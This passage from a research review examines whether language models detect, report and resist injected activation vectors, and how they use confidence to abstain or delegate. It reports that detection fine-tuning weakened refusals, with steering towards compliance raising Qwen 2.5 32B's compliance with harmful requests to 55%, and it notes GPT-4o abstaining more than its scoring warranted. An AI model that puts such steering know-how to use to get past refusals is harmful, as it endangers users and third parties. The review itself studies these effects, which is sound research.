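- An eighth contained a random vector of the same size, and the model learned to answer that it detected nothing.
- An eighth contained no injection.

The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities.

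The researchers then tested the models on 121 concepts left out of training. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models raised a false alarm on clean trials in this test, though Gemma 2 9B did so on 4% to 6% of clean trials when the researchers compared injection positions.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected models to be able to learn this, because a change is easy to detect if it is large compared with the usual variation in the same direction. If *v* is the injected vector, α its strength and Σ the covariance matrix that describes how the activity normally varies, the signal-to-noise ratio is

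SNR = α √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*).

In the simplest case, where *v* has length 1 and the activity varies independently with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, this is α/σ. Detection should then rise steeply once the strength passes some threshold. Gemma detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

But the trained models did not detect every kind of change. The researchers computed concept vectors in several other ways and scaled them all to the same size. When a method's vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), Gemma detected 64% to 96% of them. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%. It had evidently learned to recognise a family of directions, perhaps partly because the training had taught it to ignore random ones. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models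 out of their own tests because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity.

### Many injected vectors, one direction

To find out how the trained Gemma detects an injection, Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran the model with and without one and took the difference in activity at each layer. This difference shows how the injected vector has changed by the time it reaches that layer. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction.

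For 18 concepts outside the training set, the cosine similarity between the difference and the detection direction was about 0.2 at layer 28, the injection layer, and rose gradually to about 0.75 at layer 41, the final layer. Vectors for different concepts start in different directions, and the later layers turn them towards a common one.

The researchers also fitted a formula, Δ = *Av* + *b*, that predicts the final difference Δ from the injected vector *v*. When they added the predicted difference at layer 41 of a clean run, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as after a real injection (0.502). The probability was 0.348 in a clean run with nothing added and 0.326 when they added the original vector at layer 41. The layers between the injection and layer 41 therefore convert the vector into something the report depends on.

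Part of this convergence would occur under almost any mechanism, because the last layer holds activity that is about to become words, and a model that answers "I detect" for every concept must end up with similar activity each time. For the concept "anger", the predicted difference strongly favoured "Yes" and strongly disfavoured "No". The gradual turn in the earlier layers is more informative, as is the finding that removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. To bring detection close to its level without an injection, the researchers had to hold attention at its clean values in every layer from 29 to 41. The trained detector is apparently spread across many layers, unlike the gate and router heads that Zou and colleagues found in models without such training.

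The original Gemma also transforms injected vectors in a predictable way, but the result doesn't trigger the trained model's report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the training redirected an existing process rather than building a new one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the gradual turn as consistent with the circuit it reports, in which many different evidence carriers act on shared gates.

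On this account, detection produces a signal that the model can put into words, but the signal doesn't feed back to cancel the injection's other effects. That would explain why a model could report steering without being able to resist it.

### Steering the trained models towards wrong answers

To measure resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions, paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, and injected a vector for the wrong answer at six strengths. They counted steering as successful if the model gave that wrong answer. They tested five of the seven models before and after the detection training.

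| Model | Injections detected after training | Steering success before training | Steering success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Steering success rose in every model, by 4 to 25 percentage points. But this measure makes the original models look more resistant by comparison, because strong steering often made them incoherent and incoherent answers don't count as successes. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the original model's answers were the targeted wrong answer. Its success rate would be 18% overall, but 40% among its coherent answers. A trained model that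 stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer 40% of the time would look more than twice as easy to steer, although both models gave that answer equally often when coherent. The share of questions that a steered model still answers correctly would be a better measure of resistance.

The detection rates in the table also come from trials in which the researchers asked directly about injected thoughts, not from the trials with factual questions. A model that has learned to answer one kind of question about its activity may not run the same check while recalling a capital city. To show that a model noticed the steering but did not resist it, a researcher would need to measure both detection and resistance for the same injection.

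### Damage from the training

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities it doesn't target, and here the damage was sometimes severe. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. Gemma also showed the largest rise in steering success.

Training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the strongest steering towards compliance, it complied with 19% before and 55% after. Steering therefore raised compliance more in the trained model (32 points) than in the original (18 points), but much of the gap between the models existed without steering.

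Fonseca Rivera and Africa accept that fine-tuning itself probably contributed to the loss of resistance, along with the separation between detection and the rest of the model's processing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests a more specific link for refusals. It had found that weakening refusal makes injections easier to detect, and it interprets the new result as another sign that refusal and detection are in tension.

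The table gives some reason to think that detection didn't make the models easier to steer on factual questions. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% of injections and became only slightly easier to steer, whereas DeepSeek 7B detected half of them and lost more resistance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe Gemma as having the strongest detection and the largest loss of resistance, but Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections and lost only about half as much resistance. Five models are too few to be sure, especially when they differ in so many other ways.

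A better test would weaken the adapter by multiplying its weights by a number below 1. At a multiplier of 0.7, Gemma still detected 77% of injections and its accuracy in maths recovered to 66.5%. If its resistance to wrong answers also recovered at that setting, general damage would be the most likely explanation for the loss. Another useful comparison would be a copy of Gemma given the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

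Even if damage explains the whole loss, the training did not visibly increase resistance. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem, because damage could have hidden a gain and because the training rewarded models only for reporting what they detected, not for using it in any other way. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance would probably require training models to answer correctly despite an injection, and they leave open whether detection and resistance would then compete for the same capacity.

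Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, observed somewhat similar behavior in reasoning models that had no detection training. After a warning, the models often wrote about a conflict between two topics but still answered about the injected one.

### Returning to the question while the push continues

Steered models do sometimes recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated subjects at every token they wrote. They define endogenous steering resistance as recovery from irrelevant steering during a response. They measured its most visible form, in which the model explicitly starts again and its last attempt is better than its first.

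The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only when the steered model used words such as "Wait, that's not right".

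In one transcript on their project page, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards human body positions. The model told the user to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how many times they felt a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, which scored 75 but still included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

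Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved their answers in less than 1%. No model started again in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. The effect doesn't depend on how the researchers made the vectors, since Llama improved its answer at about the same rate (3.6%) when they used vectors made from the topics of random Wikipedia articles.

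The difference may not be due to size. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model of its size, and the researchers steered it earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% for Gemma 2 27B and about 60% for three of the smaller models. They chose that layer because it gave clearer results, and they suggest that steering early leaves more layers in which the model can compensate.

### Removing features and prompting for self-monitoring

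McKenzie and colleagues looked for features that might detect when a response has gone off topic. They took unsteered answers to their 38 prompts, shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong prompt, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They then set these features to zero while steering the model, and compared the results with those from zeroing random features of similar activity. In a separate experiment, without changing the features, they added a line to the prompt that told the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed that it was drifting.

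| Condition (Llama 3.3 70B, steered) | Starts again | Starts again and improves | Share of restarts that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

Removing the features cut restarts by about 25%, and the prompt raised them roughly fourfold. The last column, which I calculated from the other two, hardly changes. The features and the prompt therefore seem to affect whether the model restarts, but not how likely a restart is to help.

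Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that wandered off topic, admitted it and started again. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, but only from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to wander. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model started again under steering. At best, it recovered in 18.3% of responses, up from 0.4%, but the share of its restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

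McKenzie and colleagues suggest that real self-monitoring may require more than imitating self-correction. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steering limits how well restarts succeed, whatever prompts them. The model may correctly detect that its answer is off topic (monitoring) but be unable to get back on topic (control), because the steering that disrupted its first attempt is still acting on its second.

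### How strongly the paper claims a checking circuit

The paper's February 2026 preprint described the removal of the 26 features as causal evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". It called the features off-topic detectors and concluded that they specifically support metacognitive monitoring.

McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious in the current version, which the ICML machine-learning conference accepted. They now refer to self-correction-associated features and don't claim to have found a clearly defined circuit for detecting off-topic text. One reason is a further experiment on 20 new prompts. Of the 26 features, 18 were more active in mismatched answers and eight were more active in matched ones. If the 18 were detectors and the other eight were included by accident, only removing the 18 should have mattered. But removing either group had a similar effect.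 The model started again in 23 of 239 responses with all the features in place, 13 of 239 without the 18, and 11 of 240 without the eight. These numbers are small, and the researchers say they can't fully interpret the result. The eight may have some inhibitory role.

Some of the features could also affect restarts without detecting anything. Their labels include hesitation markers in speech, expressions of dismay at a mistake, and the assistant's need to correct or clarify something. Removing such features might make the model less likely to write words like "wait", and a response without such words doesn't count as a restart. The researchers' evidence of detection is that the features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages that the model went on to correct as in answers that were on topic from the start. This shows that the features respond to off-topic writing, but linking them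 to the decision to restart would require a comparison with off-topic passages that the model never corrected.

The researchers' project page has not caught up with the paper's caution. It still says that they "found circuits that drive the behavior".

### Its internal state or its own words

A steered model that has answered a question about probability with two paragraphs about standing and sitting could start again simply because it has reread them. The current version of the paper tests this by giving Llama 3.3 70B off-topic text from steered responses as the start of its answer, then letting it continue without steering. The table shows how often it started again, depending on the text and the steering.

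| | Answer so far is on topic | Answer so far is off topic |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 7.0% to 13.5% |
| Steering | Not reported | 2% to 3% |

The model restarted its answer even when no steering had disturbed its internal states, so off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a restart. If anything, steering seems to make restarts less effective. About 95% of restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those with it.

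The two rates are only roughly comparable because the steered responses came from prompts that had produced long off-topic answers. This leaves out cases where the model corrected itself early, so the steered rate is below the 7.4% of the main experiment. But even 7.4% is no higher than most of the rates without steering.

The lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* accepts that the visible restart often comes from the model reading its own off-topic text. The method for finding the 26 features also suggests this, because the researchers used mismatched text from unsteered runs and so selected features that respond to the text itself.

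McKenzie and colleagues argue that rereading doesn't fully explain the recoveries, because the model also has to stay on topic while the steering continues. They scored how well Llama answered the question after the restart in 447 successful recoveries, and the average was 54.5. When they gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, the average was 30.4, and with no opening it was 8.7. On-topic text therefore helps, but it doesn't fully account for the quality of the answers after a real restart.

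I doubt that the difference shows internal resistance. The researchers picked the 447 responses because the model had recovered in them, so their scores would be high even if luck had played a large part. The continuations they compared them with were not selected this way. A real restart also follows a written admission of error, and that text may itself steer the model away from the error. A fairer comparison would be to rerun the model from the same admission many times and keep every continuation.

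A restart prompted by rereading can still count as control, but it isn't evidence of access to an internal state. Logan's typists had one check that relied on the screen and another on their fingers. The results from McKenzie and colleagues so far are closer to the check on the screen.

### Why the two studies don't make a double dissociation

One study showed detection without resistance, and the other showed recovery without detection training. Together they seem to form a double dissociation, but neither measured both abilities on the same disturbance.

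Fonseca Rivera and Africa changed the models' weights and asked about brief injections in late layers, whereas McKenzie and colleagues mostly used unmodified models and steered them continuously, in earlier layers in Llama's case. Gemma 2 9B appears in both studies, but it rarely restarted before any training, and nobody has reported whether the version trained to detect injections restarts more often. Llama 3.3 70B may be able to report the steering it recovers from, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't ask it to.

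The researchers also did not measure correction without any report. Every recovery they counted includes a statement that something has gone wrong, because their judge looks for such statements. The statement is about the answer ("I made a mistake") and not the model's internal state, but it is still a report. They did try to measure silent recovery with a second judge that rated whether a response drifted back on topic, but it was unreliable. Responses that it scored 8 or more out of 10 received an average of 3.3 from a person, and some of them had never been off topic.

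### Measuring detection and recovery together

The missing experiment would measure both abilities in one model, for the same disturbance, before the model has written anything it could reread. Llama 3.3 70B is a good candidate because it sometimes restarts without special training. In *Latent Introspection*, it also distinguished injection trials from control trials with 75% accuracy when given a suitable prompt. The experiment could run as follows:

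1. Ask the model to explain something, such as how to calculate probability, and steer it towards an unrelated concept while it reads the question. Use several strengths, and leave some trials without steering.
2. Stop just before the model writes its first word and make two copies of the run, including all the internal activity so far.
3. In one copy, switch off the steering and ask whether anyone has injected a concept, and which. In the other, keep the steering on and let the model answer the original question.
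4. Score the report for detection, identification and false alarms. Score the answer for how well it stays on topic from start to finish, and count explicit restarts separately.
5. Repeat the procedure with parts of the model removed, and check each time that it can still answer ordinary questions without steering.

With two copies of a model, the report and the answer start from the same internal state and neither can influence the other, which researchers can't arrange with human subjects.

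*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) comes closest to this design. It tests models that process both images and text. Each model sees a plain grey image while the researchers inject a concept such as "airplane". The model fills in three fields: what it sees, whether there was an injection, and what the injected thought was. A single trial shows whether the model detected the concept, named it, and kept it out of its description of the image. But keeping a word out of one field is much simpler than recovering a derailed explanation. The fields also belong to one response, so an earlier answer can affect a later one.

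Testing the model's self-report also requires control questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares how far an injection pushes Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" on a question about an injected thought and on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?". The paper concludes that a general bias towards "yes" confounds simple yes-or-no tests in small models. In the combined experiment, a third copy of each run could be used to ask an unrelated question.

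Recovery is rare, so the experiment would have to be large. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 5,000 responses in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. McKenzie and colleagues used about that many. Adding the prompt to self-monitor would raise recoveries to about 15%, so about 1,100 responses in each condition would be enough to detect a similar proportional fall. But the prompt might create a link between noticing and correcting that the model doesn't ordinarily have, so researchers should run the experiment both with and without it.

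The removals should include both the 26 features and the parts that affect detection reports, such as the gate heads. If removing the gate heads abolished reports but left recovery unchanged, and removing the features abolished recovery but left reports unchanged, that would be the double dissociation that the two existing studies only suggest. The timing of recoveries would also matter. If the model never changed course until off-topic words had appeared, the two abilities might be separate only because reports draw on internal activity and corrections draw on the text already written. If, at a given steering strength, answers stayed on topic from the first word more often when the other copy had detected the steering, the internal signal might be contributing to control too.

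Training could provide a second test on the same model. Researchers could train one copy to report injections, a second to answer correctly despite them, and a third on an unrelated task for the same number of steps, then test all three for detection and resistance. The third copy would show how much resistance a model loses through fine-tuning alone, which is the comparison most needed to interpret Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results. If the second copy also became better at reporting injections without being trained to report them, that would be hard to explain unless the two abilities had something in common.

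## Whether models act on their own confidence and revise their reasoning

In ordinary use, a model answers some questions correctly and others wrongly. If its internal activity differs between the two, it could use that difference to warn the user, decline to answer or work through the problem again. Researchers can therefore study monitoring and control through a model's confidence, without injecting anything into the model. How well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones is a separate question from whether it does anything useful with that ability.

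### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and reports 60% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 wrong answers. If it instead reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its sensitivity would be perfect, but its calibration would be terrible because only 60% of its answers are right.

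When a model says only "I know" or "I don't know", researchers often measure sensitivity with type 2 *d*′. ("Type 2" means that the judgement is about the answer, whereas a type 1 judgement is about the question.) A hit is an "I know" on a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is an "I know" on one it gets wrong. The formula has the same form as the one for detecting injections:

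*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Suppose the model outputs "I know" on 80% of the 60 questions it gets right and on 40% of the 40 it gets wrong. Then *d*′ = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A value of 0 would mean it outputs "I know" equally often whether it is right or wrong.

A common measure for graded confidence is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. In the example it is 0.7, if ties count as half.

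Counting how often a model's claims about itself are true can be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its claims matched its performance on 90.7% of them. But a model with the same accuracy that always claimed to know would have matched on 92.7%. The published figures imply that Gemini claimed to know the answers to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Its *d*′, which measures how well its claims distinguished the two groups, was therefore only 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5's claims matched its performance less often (81.9%), but it claimed to know the answers to only 53% of the questions it got wrong, and its *d*′ was 0.95.

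How researchers ask for confidence also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75% of confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, while a scale from 0 to 20 gave a more informative signal. They also point out that AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task. Some researchers therefore compare a model's sensitivity with the sensitivity its task performance would allow, which can reverse the ranking of models.

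None of these measures shows where a model's confidence comes from. A model could do fairly well on them just by saying "I don't know" to every question about an obscure date.

### The value of acting on confidence

The invented model can also show the difference between having a signal and using it. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 if it abstains.

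| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Answer only after "I know" | 48 | 16 | 36 | 32 |
| Abstain on 36 questions at random | 38.4 | 25.6 | 36 | 12.8 |

The model's monitoring is the same in each row, because it would label the same 64 questions "I know". The rows differ only in how the model uses that judgement.

A model can sometimes do better by ignoring its confidence judgement. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point instead of a whole point, the model would score 50 by answering everything and 44 by answering selectively. A model that rarely abstains may therefore have poor monitoring, or it may have good monitoring but give little weight to errors. The same ambiguity applies to the capuchins that hardly ever skipped a trial.

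### Handing a question to a teammate

Language models can imitate a person who is unsure, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied what models chose to do rather than what they said about themselves. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's number of correct answers. The prompt shows how well the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should hand those over.

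Ackerman first tested each model on the questions without the game. The questions came from two collections, one of difficult science problems and one of obscure facts, and he used each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He then calculated how well a model's success in the first test predicted its decision to answer in the game, after controlling for surface features the model could have used, including the question's topic, its length and how hard people had rated it.

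Many models did better than these features could explain, and newer ones generally did better than older ones. But success predicted the decisions only weakly. The partial correlation, which would be 1 for perfect prediction, never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Success in the first test is a rough stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For some models Ackerman could also use the probabilities they had given to the answer options. He summarised these as entropy,

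*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 2 if it spreads it evenly over four. Most of these models handed over the questions on which their entropy had been higher, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. A model can't read these probabilities directly, since they come out after the last layer, but its earlier activity may carry much the same information. For these models, Ackerman also controlled for their estimates of how many college-educated people would know each answer.

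The models also relied on misleading cues, which made up nearly 30% of the surface features that predicted their decisions. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Some models, especially OpenAI's, hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than its better player would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

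A model could delegate without judging itself, because if no answer is strongly active, the token for "delegate" may be more probable than any answer. Ackerman tried a version in which the model could write only "answer" or "delegate", and models could still succeed. This makes direct competition between tokens a less likely explanation. It would also be useful to check whether another model's entropy predicts the decisions equally well, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

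### Changing an answer without seeing it

Ackerman used his Second Chance Game to test whether a model knows what it would say, which is different from knowing that it can answer a question. He showed the model a question from the first test, told it that its earlier answer had been wrong and asked for a different one. He didn't show it the earlier answer, so the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

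Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which he told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. He measured

lift = (changes when told "wrong" − changes when told "lost") / (100% − changes when told "lost").

If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told they were wrong, its lift would be 37.5%, which is the 30-point increase divided by the 80 points possible. The best models achieved about half of the possible increase.

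Ackerman also checked whether models changed their answers by picking at random, choosing implausible options or making their choices noisier. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When they changed an answer, they usually moved to the option they had ranked second, and their entropy didn't rise.

Ackerman takes this as evidence that these models can model themselves. The result could also come from a simpler process, in which the word "wrong" makes the model suppress whichever option is currently strongest. That would be control of an internal state, like avoiding the word "France", but it wouldn't require the model to represent the option as its own earlier answer. The models also changed their answers more often when they were initially uncertain. Ackerman points out that this is odd if they are simulating their earlier selves,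 because the answers they are surest they gave should be the easiest to avoid.

### Steering confidence in Gemma

Ackerman's results are correlations. To show that confidence causes a model to abstain, researchers have to change the confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They first asked the questions without letting the models abstain and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They then asked again, with abstaining as a fifth option. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe, although every question had a correct option.

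In the first round, when GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its first-round confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. It was more likely to abstain than to answer unless its confidence was above about 77%.

Under the scoring rule from the invented example, GPT-4o would have scored 27.4 points per 100 questions by answering everything, 16.6 by abstaining as it did, and 11.9 by abstaining equally often at random. Its choices of when to abstain were better than random, but it abstained too often for that rule. Abstaining as it did would have raised its score only if each wrong answer lost at least 1.5 points. The prompt had asked for caution, so GPT-4o may have been following that instruction.

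The intervention used Gemma 3 27B. For each question that the model answered correctly, the researchers calculated a margin,

*m* = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining).

They averaged Gemma's activity over 25 questions with a high margin and subtracted the average over 25 with a low one. They then steered the model on 500 other questions by adding this vector to its activity or subtracting it. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

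The effect is large, but the vector mixes two things, because on high-margin questions the model both favours an answer and doesn't favour abstaining. Adding the vector could make Gemma more confident, or it could just make it less likely to pick the fifth option, abstaining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that steering can also change abstention without a confidence vector. Steering the small model Qwen3-4B along directions taken from abstention rather than confidence raised or lowered its abstention rate accordingly, while random vectors had no effect.

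Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible paths. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so a shift of probability away from abstaining is nearly the same thing as the decision. The analysis therefore can't show that confidence in the answer changed first and the decision followed. The accuracy of the answers Gemma did give fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes of steering, which suggests that steering mostly changed how readily it answered and had little to do with which answers were likely to be correct.

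The experiment shows that something in the middle layers, well before the output, strongly influences whether Gemma answers, but not that Gemma represents its own uncertainty. As with Carruthers's monkeys, Gemma might choose the fifth option just because no other option is attractive enough.

### Following an instructed threshold

Kumaran and colleagues also changed the rule and left the confidence alone. They told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold *T*, and varied *T* from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first round still predicted which questions they would skip. (Gemma needed a reworded prompt before it abstained much at all.)

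For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was roughly

*T* = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have *T* = confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. It gave its own confidence more weight than the instruction called for, but it started from a strong tendency to abstain.

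This is good evidence of flexible control, since the same confidence led to different choices when the instruction changed. A habit of skipping hard-looking questions would explain this pattern only if the threshold could adjust the habit. However, the confidence in these calculations is the researchers' measure, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions, and may not be what the model compared with *T*.

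The researchers also asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the answer probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities. The models therefore seem to decide whether to abstain using information that the probabilities don't capture and that stated confidence partly reflects.

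### What stated confidence tracks

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that models' stated confidence is more closely related to whether they stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right. Each of eight models answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it could later withdraw the answer. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether an answer is right, it should predict abstaining mainly because models abstain more when they are wrong, but the results did not fit that pattern.

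Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted the decision with how well it predicted the truth:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for answer probabilities. The pattern also held for the four models that write out their reasoning before answering.

A gap between how well stated confidence predicts a model's decisions and how well it predicts correctness is weak evidence on its own. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, that confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. For the four models that don't write out their reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence everything that the answer probabilities could predict. If the remainder were only noise, it should have predicted neither the decision nor correctness.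 It still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

The activity inside Gemma 4 31B fits this too. Just after the model had answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The best probe for whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Before the model had answered, the probe for abstaining reached only 0.68, so most of the signal formed as it answered.

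Kumaran then took the direction that distinguishes high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the answer probabilities, and steered Gemma along the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already abstained rarely. Steering along a direction specific to the answer probabilities also changed whether it abstained, so the decision seems to depend on at least two separable signals.

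This is some of the best evidence that, in ordinary use, models draw on shared internal activity to report their confidence and to control what they do. The model states how likely its answer is to be right, but the internal state behind that statement has more to do with whether the model will stand by the answer. Kumaran calls this state commit-readiness. Similarly, a person who says "I'm 90% sure" may be reporting a decision to stop looking for another answer.

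The timing of the measurements could explain part of the gap. The model rated its confidence and decided whether to send its answer after reading the finished text, whereas the answer probabilities come from just before that. An answer that looks convincing could raise both the rating and the chance that the model sends it. The steering result shows that internal activity matters, but that activity may have come from the model evaluating its own text.

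### Training models to know what they know

Kumaran suggests that training could tie the internal state after an answer more closely to correctness. Park and colleagues trained the self-report itself. They used an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trial and error:

1. Make many copies of the model and change the weights of each copy slightly at random.
2. Ask every copy trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answers.
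3. Give each copy 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 whenever it said that it didn't know.
4. Move the original weights towards the changes that scored above average, and repeat.

In symbols, the new weights are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (α/*N*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the random change to copy *i*, *F*ᵢ is how far its score was above or below the average, *N* is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step.

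Subtracting 1 from each of these rewards gives +1, −1 and 0, the scoring rule of the invented example. The training therefore rewards a model as if it had answered only when it claimed to know. If the training had rewarded only accurate claims, a model could have earned the reward every time by giving wrong answers on purpose and always saying "no".

| Model | *d*′ before | *d*′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
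|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

According to the published figures, if Qwen 2.5 3B had answered only when it claimed to know the answer, before training it would have scored 3.6 points more per 100 questions than if it had abstained equally often at random. After training, the advantage would have been 19.6 points.

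A model might do this by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. To test for that, the researchers taught a model invented facts and then gave it the self-knowledge training on real trivia only. It became better at judging which of the invented facts it knew. General ideas about what is hard to remember would be little help with invented facts. Training a second model to predict the first one's successes, as in the study by Binder and colleagues, would further test whether the first model can predict them better than an outsider can.

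The researchers also report that the improvement carried over to a prompt that let the model answer "I don't know", a format they never used in training. This is modest evidence that more accurate reports can lead to better choices, although the training in this study rewarded correct answers as well as accurate reports. By contrast, the models that learned to detect injections became no better at resisting them. Most of the gain came from a small share of the weight changes, which could mean that a specialised part of the network is responsible but doesn't establish it.

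### Checking the page and sensing an error

Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out long working before they answer. They often stop partway to check a step or try another approach, and a return to an earlier point is called backtracking. This behavior looks like metacognition, but it can happen in two ways.

The model may reread a wrong step and notice the mistake, as it could with the $89 in the problem about Carmen's money. Or its internal activity may contain signs of a problem that don't appear in its written text.

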